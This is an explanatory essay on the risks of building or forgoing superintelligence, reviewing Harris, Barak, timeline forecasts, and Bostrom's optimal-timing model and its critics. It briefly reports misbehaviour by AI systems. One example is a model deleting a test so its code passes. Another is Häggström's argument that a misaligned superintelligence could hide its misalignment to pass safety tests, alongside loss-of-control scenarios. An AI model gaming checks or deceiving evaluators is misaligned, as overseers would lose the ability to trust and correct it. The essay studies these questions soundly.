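# The risk of not building AI and the risk of leaving superintelligence in a few hands

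## Why neither building superintelligence nor refusing to looks safe

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies openly aim to. People who think they may succeed disagree about what to fear. Some expect humans to lose control of the machine. Others worry more about the company or government that controls it, or that humanity will reject the technology and keep living with diseases it might have cured. In 2015 the American neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris expressed all of these fears in a short essay, Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, and his argument still covers most of the issues.

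### Harris's argument

The brain is made of ordinary matter and has general intelligence, so Harris sees no reason why a computer could not have it too, provided people keep improving computers. He expects such a machine to surpass people, because a laptop already beats its owner at memory and arithmetic, and a machine with general intelligence would keep those advantages unless its designers deliberately limited it. Harris calls this machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he is describing superintelligence. Most writers now use AGI to mean AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

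Harris considers what would happen if the builders succeeded completely and their machine behaved exactly as they intended. It would relieve people of drudgery and most intellectual work. Because it would be a perfect labour-saving device, the cost of making further devices would fall towards the cost of the raw materials. No law of economics guarantees people jobs under every possible technology, so everyone but the machines' owners would be, in Harris's phrase, "free to starve", while the owners grew enormously rich.

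Harris acknowledges that the step from abundance to starvation depends on politics, since people would starve only if the owners were unwilling to share the new wealth. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes that many economists doubt AI will create a permanent underclass. He adds that a democratic government could not ignore economic pain that hit most of its voters. But he is much less confident that countries will stay democratic. A tax official ordered to harass the government's opponents can leak the order or resign, while an obedient AI system will do neither. Harris's scenario could therefore still happen if the poor lost their political leverage as well as their wages.

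Harris next considers how other governments might react to a superintelligent machine, which could wage war, on the ground and over computer networks, with unprecedented power. If Russia or China learned that a Silicon Valley company was about to switch one on, its leaders would have to choose between acting at once and living at the mercy of the owner. A rumour might be enough, because the incentive to strike first depends on what a rival believes. The prize in such a contest is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. A state would have one if AI gave it missile defences and cyberweapons good enough to neutralise every other country's nuclear forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the holder could then shut down every competing AI programme by threat or by force. That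 might produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world in which one decision-maker holds ultimate control, whether that is an unchallengeable world government or a company in the same position.

American strategists now plan for this contest in public. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that the think tank RAND has advised the United States on securing "geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence". RAND recommends keeping options open, since nobody knows how the next phase will go, and building technology to verify possible agreements with other countries. This falls well short of the frenzy Harris imagined, but it bears out his expectation that states would treat superintelligence as a strategic prize.

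Everything so far assumes that the AI will obey people, and Harris thinks obedience will be hard to secure. Researchers call this task alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a model to fix some software until it passes a test, and the model deletes the test, the model is misaligned in a small way. Harris imagines a machine that is no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but runs a million times faster. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 20,000 years' worth. He asks why such a machine would keep taking direction from people.

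Speed alone does not give an AI a motive to disobey, and the evidence about the motives of existing systems is mildly reassuring. Barak observes that when current models go wrong, the failure is still related to the task. They follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent, or break a common-sense limit to finish the task, but they mostly do not fake the work while pursuing an unrelated aim. He cannot rule out that more capable models will. If they did, and people permanently lost control, the result would be an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which would include a worldwide tyranny that never ended, even if everyone survived it, but not a terrible war from which societies recovered.

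The decision to run these risks may fall to very few people. Harris pictures ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch. He asks whether any single company or research group should be able to decide humanity's fate, and says the question "nearly answers itself". Yet he expects something like this to happen, because people will be tempted to build superintelligence for good reasons. It might help with Alzheimer's disease, climate change and economic instability, so he says "the only thing nearly as scary" as building it is "the prospect of not building one". Harris spends hardly more than a sentence on this last claim. He doesn't estimate how much harm refusing would do, or give any reason to think that narrower kinds of AI could not do the same work.

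Harris closes by arguing that the most dangerous innovations in AI are also the most tempting, unlike in synthetic biology. His example is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If each improved AI sped up the work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI progresses very fast because AI does the research. A developer might, for instance, make ten years' worth of progress in six months without buying more chips.

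### Building, holding and using

Harris's essay, like much of the later debate, conflates three questions: whether to build superintelligence, who should hold it, and who may use it. His remark about Alzheimer's disease is a reason to build it but has no bearing on who should be in charge. His remark about ten young men is a reason to object to the present holders, and someone could share that objection while wanting a public body to build superintelligence right away.

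Holding a model is different from using it. The holder has the trained parameters, the numbers that make a model what it is, and decides what the model will do and for whom. A user sends it requests. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, currently sells a single model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic holds the model in both cases.

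The distinction between those who hold a model and those who use it disappears when the model is open-weight, since anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025 and cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

The fear of "ungoverned access" can be about a few insiders who use the strongest system and answer to nobody, or about a whole population that uses it without limits. Barak describes the resulting trade-off as one between control and distribution. Restricting frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to trusted parties keeps them from terrorists but gives the trusted parties an advantage over everybody else. Publishing them removes that advantage but lets terrorists use the models too.

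### What people propose

Those who want to build superintelligence soon stress the harm of delay. Barak cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI might prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. If that is even roughly right, an earlier start would have saved some of the people who die every day. Bostrom has developed this idea into a calculation of when to launch.

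Others want to stop, for a time or indefinitely, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers proceed as fast as they can. Christiano would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, wants an emergency stop almost immediately.

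Another response is to let a careful developer lead. Its supporters assume that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, and would rather a cautious company or an alliance of democracies did so first. Amodei has written that democracies might turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" over autocracies.

That same advantage alarms people who don't want any one person or group to control superintelligence. A perfectly aligned system obeys whoever commands it, and a small group with such a system could attempt a coup without first winning over soldiers and officials. Barak rejects even a comfortable future under "a small group of unelected humans".

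Advocates of wide access would give strong AI to ordinary citizens, journalists and small businesses, who could use it to watch their governments and protect their computers. This works only if the technology does not help attackers more than it helps defenders. Barak expects defenders to have the advantage in cybersecurity but is less sure about biological weapons.

Several of these proposals are compatible. A person can favour building soon and spreading the result widely, or favour a pause now and shared control afterwards. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, which Amadori and colleagues sort into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine also predicts rapid progress, but holds that the builders will lose control. The replacement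 doctrine predicts that AI will take over much human work without overturning the military and political order. Someone who believes in dominance will care about almost nothing except who controls superintelligence, while someone who expects control to fail will think this hardly matters, because every builder would fail in the same way. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between doctrines. This may explain why the same person can call for a pause one month and for an American lead the next.

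### How soon it might arrive

The dispute is urgent in December 2026 because AI has advanced so quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in testing before their November release, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis the same month. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace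 the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a much lower estimate on 27 November in a conversation hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

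Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident in the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion requires. Better AI would have to keep finding ways to get more progress from a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, through many orders of magnitude, before the gains ran out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argues the other side in the same conversation, puts the probability of an explosion above one half. He expects the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for large amounts of data, to disappear once AI does the research. Both think even the lower probability is high enough to require a plan. Their host, Patel, had already moved most of the way to Kokotajlo's position. Earlier in the year Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts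 AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Much of the new confidence comes from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues derive from this a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a figure that high by November at under 4%. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is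 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The estimate is a weak basis for exact dates. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. The AI Futures Project supports its forecast with several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of these also use Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from separate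 companies.

An acceleration in AI research alone would not show that AI is about to transform the world. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the prevailing view among AI safety researchers into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. METR's findings bear mainly on the automation of research. Harris's fear of sudden mass unemployment also depends on the claim about rapid transformation, but electricity took decades to change how people lived.

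## The case that waiting costs the lives of people now alive

Harris thought that never building superintelligence would be nearly as scary as building it, but he did not work out what people would lose without it. Bostrom (2026) tries to do so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks which launch date would be best for people already alive, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake.

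### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. A patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months without a bypass, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how much risk he can tolerate, how much better he would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available while he can still wait.

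In this comparison, humanity is already ill. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure the diseases of old age and restore old people to youthful health, so people would also die if it were never built.

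Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, extinction is far worse because it prevents every later generation. Bostrom took the impersonal view in much of his earlier work, and he leaves what it implies for timing to another paper. He also ignores what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, already lists among his points that the person-affecting view favours speed. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worries that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity.

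### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the argument, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

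Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still give the average person a remaining life expectancy of 56 years, 16 more than abstaining would. Hardly anyone would live 56 years, because the figure averages a 96% chance of immediate death with a 4% chance of an enormously long life.

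The general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, so abstaining is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

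If life after the launch is twice as good, the tolerable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to life, so that people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the tolerable risk drops to 33%. It rises to 67% if those 60 years are twice as good and to 93% if they are ten times as good.

These are probabilities of extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so on the same assumptions people could tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment, plausibly as high as 100%.

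### How long to wait for a safer launch

A patient can postpone surgery until the surgeon improves, and developers can postpone a launch while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk shrinks by a constant proportion each year. If it is P₀ today, then at time t it is P₀ × e^(−kt), where k measures how fast safety research progresses. Meanwhile people go on dying at the old rate, so a person alive today has a probability of e^(−m₀t) of living to see the launch. Expected years of life are

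E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while waiting, and the part after it counts the years that follow a successful launch. Setting the derivative to zero shows that E(t) is greatest when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Solving for the time gives t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)], the formula in the paper's appendix with k in place of Bostrom's r. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that the best wait is zero.

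The rule works because it ends the wait when another year would gain as much as it loses. If m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and k is 0.1, the target risk is 19%. Waiting one more year at that risk gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Dying forfeits the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 81% likely, so the expected loss is about 2% of that long life. Over the same year, the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth of 19%, or 1.9 percentage points, and the person gets an ordinary year of life, worth another 0.07% of 1,400 years. These gains also total about 2%.

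If the risk today is 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Speed of safety progress (k) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 50% | 700 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 years | 32% | 770 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% | 899 |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 2.4% | 1,269 |

An early launch is best when progress is either very slow or very fast. If k, the rate of progress, is 0.01, ten years of research would reduce the risk only from 50% to 45%. In that time 22% of the people waiting would die, and their life expectancy would fall from 700 years to 606. When k is below about 0.024, it is best not to wait. When k is 1, three years of research remove nearly all the risk, so waiting longer gains little. The best launch date is furthest away, at just under ten years, when k is about 0.08, because progress is then fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to remove the risk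 quickly.

Bostrom's own table shows the same pattern. His figures differ slightly because he states progress as a percentage reduction per year. At 10% a year, the wait is 9.4 years. The table contains one misprint, which a commenter found after Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. If the risk is 95% and safety improves by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not the printed 14.3.

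A more serious weakness is the model's constant yearly death rate of one in forty, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so most people could wait ten years at little risk. If we use the real death rate of about 0.75% a year and keep k at 0.1, the target risk falls from 19% to about 6% and the best wait doubles to about 20 years. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive would die at a faster rate as they aged, but the model still overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

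### Discounting and the value of extra years

The calculation so far counts a year of life the same whether it comes next year or in the year 3000. Planners often give later years less weight, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The tolerable risk in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

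Discounting also lengthens the best wait. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. With progress of 1% a year, the recommendation changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high, but this is true only if safety research makes reasonable progress. With progress of 1% a year, the waits in his table range from 29 to 97 years for every starting risk of 50% or more.

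A higher discount rate can favor launching sooner if superintelligence makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the good years to begin earlier. Raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when life after a launch is twice as good, the starting risk is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year. But with a 3% discount rate and the same safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it.

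People may also value each extra year less as life gets longer. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which the value of x years grows as x to the power of 0.74, so doubling someone's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable. In the example where life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, this curve extends the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is then about 21%. In the simple choice without discounting, it would lower the tolerable risk only from 97% to 93%. Someone who accepts the rest of the model could still reject the surgery argument, but only by valuing additional centuries much less than this curve implies.

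### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once someone has built AGI, a term he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Afterwards, they could examine the actual system before its release and use it to help with the research.

He therefore divides the time before launch into the years until AGI is available and a deliberate pause after that. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. At these rates, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months. Halving it again would take more than 13 years even if it kept falling by 5% a year.

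In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 10% a year until it arrives, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause is then 1.3 years, or 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%. In another, developers can choose when AGI arrives. By default it is five years away, and safety improves by 5% a year before then. Whether the risk today is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

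The exact lengths of these pauses deserve little weight. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout the results because those are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down. He has no measurements of how quickly research would go with a finished AGI in the laboratory. If the early burst of progress lasted three years, many of the best pauses would be longer.

The policy also depends on the pause actually happening. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused for 1.3 years on its own would probably lose its lead. Longer pauses would need an agreement between rivals or government action, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If nobody can arrange a pause, getting to AGI quickly only brings the dangerous moment closer.

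In reality developers would also be unsure how risky their system was. Bostrom models this by assuming seven equally likely values, between 1% and 99%, for the risk when AGI arrives. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. They learn little from one result, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly.

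When tests are available, the best policy is to let the results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 years after AGI to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available now, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 years. The average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people gain overall because good results let developers launch sooner.

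This assumes that dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence, so it could pass every test. Bostrom's model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so an AGI that researchers are still studying poses no danger. Without that assumption, building AGI early and pausing just before launch looks much less attractive, because people would face some of the risk throughout the pause.

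### People who cannot wait

An average also hides conflicts of interest. An 85-year-old with heart failure will probably die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly survive it and benefit from a safer launch. Poor or miserable people have less to lose from a gamble than people with comfortable lives. Bostrom infers that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, should want superintelligence sooner than the earlier calculations suggest, though he doesn't estimate how much sooner.

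Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, because their lives are shorter. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the years that living people have left is much smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

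Priority for the worst-off could also favour delay, depending on who counts as badly off. Some people think a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On that view, the old would gain little from a reckless launch that puts the young, who have the most to lose, at risk. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the pain and loneliness that often accompany old age, which rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

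The study is good evidence that very old people want to stay alive even when they are ill. But its questions were about trading away their own time, not about risking the lives of others. Bostrom notes that a grandparent might prefer a later launch for the sake of the grandchildren. He thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

### Consent and what people actually want

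A heart patient risks only his own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches it, though he does not ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a prohibition.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, similarly complained on LessWrong that the analysis leaves the patient's preferences out of the decision to operate. Bostrom replied that patients presumably make the final decision, and that one can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström. A developer could at most use a favourable calculation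 to argue its case to the public, and would still not be entitled to go ahead without asking.

A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared a government that blocks medical progress by pausing AI to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. Another thought delay was more like a scientist retiring a year before discovering a cure, which deprives patients of a benefit but doesn't wrong them. A ban does resemble the gunman in that it stops willing people by force. But we would also stop a surgeon by force if the operation might kill everybody in the hospital, even if the patient wanted it.

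Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to be bewildered by the question rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey of that trade-off either. Häggström adds that a defender could say people are confused about their true interests, but he considers this unacceptably paternalistic when everyone might die as a result.

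Kulveit gave examples of preferences that a count of healthy years omits. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but answered that concern for parents weighs against concern for children and that AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. This last answer concedes a lot, because people alive today have that wish, so a theory about what is good for them has reason to count it.

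How much the wish should count depends on its strength. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that governments clearly care about future people, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction "uniquely bad" when asked in the most straightforward way. Neither Habryka nor Bostrom claims that people value future generations as highly as themselves.

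The case for hurrying depends on people giving almost no weight to later generations. The commenter who found the misprint reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would launch after 8 months, at a risk of about 19%, and expect to live 1,120 years. The more generous people would wait 11 years, until the risk was about 6%, and still expect to live 1,008 years. The commenter found that the same sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's table by at least four years.

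Habryka took the point further by applying the model to the past. By the same arithmetic, any earlier generation should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, and if one had, we would probably not be here. Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might belong in a "moral parliament", in which a person gives several ethical theories a share of the vote. He had worked out the impersonal view in earlier papers in the same spirit.

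Häggström regards this as a deniability clause. If somebody objects that the policy is reckless, Bostrom can say that he only followed one perspective to its conclusion. Bostrom invites the complaint by sometimes dropping the qualification, as when he writes that the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence is surgery. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

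The commenter who reran the model also objected to the arithmetic itself. A 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same life expectancy as the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, yet the gamble seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to progress, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

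### What the result assumes about life extension

The cure for ageing does more than anything else to produce Bostrom's numbers. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, with the risk at 50% and k at 0.1, the best wait would grow from 9.5 years to 20. With k at 0.01 it would go from nothing to 74 years. For the choice between launching now and never, the tolerable risks would be:

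| Life expectancy after success | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that once the model includes discounting and diminishing value, even a life expectancy of a billion years would not make immediate launch the best choice in every ordinary case. That is true, but it answers only the objection that 1,400 is too low. It does not address the possibility that ageing will be hard to cure even for a superintelligence, or that people will live only a few decades longer.

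In Bostrom's model, death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, although he thinks clinical trials and worldwide distribution would delay the benefits of medicines from AI that falls just short of AGI. If the superintelligence's treatments took 20 years to reach everybody, about 61% of people in the model would live long enough to receive them, and the tolerable risk in the simple choice would drop only from 97% to 95%. But many old people, whose urgent need is supposed to justify hurrying, would die before the treatments came.

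Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom considers a case in which the annual death rate falls to one in 1,400 before the launch. Suppose AGI is available now, the risk is 50% and the long middle stretch of the pause brings progress of 5% a year. The best pause would then lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a discount rate of 3%, and to 14.9 at a rate of 1.5%. But he never estimates how likely such a fall is, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, although he analyzes many other uncertainties in detail.

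Another commenter recommended cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence. But he observed that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility weakens his case for hurrying, because the sick and the old would lose less by waiting for a safer superintelligence if weaker AI could help them in the meantime.

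Finally, Bostrom assumes in his model that everyone receives the benefits. The tolerable risk would fall to 77% if only one person in ten received the treatments, and to 25% if only one in a hundred did. If the treatments went only to the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might gain more than others, but places that question outside the scope of his paper.

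In the same discussion, the LessWrong user cousin_it raised a worse possibility, that the powerful might align the AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. When another commenter replied that machines would make forced labour pointless, cousin_it answered that people also seek power for the pleasure of dominating others. Bostrom's formula requires the quality of life after a successful launch to be positive. If life after the launch would be worse than death for most people, they should refuse it however small the risk of extinction, and a cure for ageing would only prolong their misery.

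## Whether giving up AI leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes

On the impersonal view, the years that living people lose while waiting for a cure for ageing matter much less than whether humanity survives. But survival can also be a reason to build superintelligence sooner. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent nuclear war and stop engineered pandemics, every year without it is another year in which one of those disasters might cause human extinction.

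### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. Humanity runs a state risk for as long as it stays in a vulnerable condition, such as having nuclear weapons or no defence against asteroids, so the total risk grows over time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year comes to about 1% over a decade and 63% over a thousand years. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and does not grow if the transition is delayed.

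McAleese (2022) uses this distinction in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to ask when superintelligence should arrive. He expects total risk to jump when somebody builds the first superintelligence and then stop rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence can prevent all other catastrophes.

McAleese takes his estimates of the other dangers from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, these state risks add up to roughly 0.003% a year. Ord was much more worried about new technology. He gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and McAleese combines this with Ord's figures for less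 familiar man-made dangers to get about 8%.

McAleese treats that 8% as step risk because it comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Engineered pandemics fit partly under both headings. Inventing the tools is a step risk, but once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the risk recurs every year.

### When delay lowers the total risk

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by one percentage point. He expects progress per researcher to slow as the easiest discoveries are made first, but thinks a growing number of researchers will roughly offset the slowdown.

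On these numbers, launching today gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, and launching next year gives it 51%, provided that nothing else destroys it in the meantime. If the risk of extinction from other dangers is 0.003% a year, the chance after waiting is still almost exactly 51%, so waiting is better. At 3% a year, it falls to 0.97 × 51%, or 49.5%, and launching today is better. The break-even point is a risk of just under 2% a year. McAleese puts it at about 1%, but he overlooks that a pandemic that wipes out humanity before a launch makes no difference to survival if the launch would have failed anyway.

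He becomes less sure about delay when he turns to new technologies, because the 8% risk from them is close to the 10% that Ord gives for AI this century. This comparison is misleading, since 8% over a century is about 0.08% a year, a twelfth of the amount by which he thinks a year of alignment research reduces the risk from AI. Waiting 50 years would add about four percentage points of risk from new technologies and remove nearly all of the 50% risk from AI. His figures therefore support a long delay, unless most of the danger from new technologies falls in the next few years.

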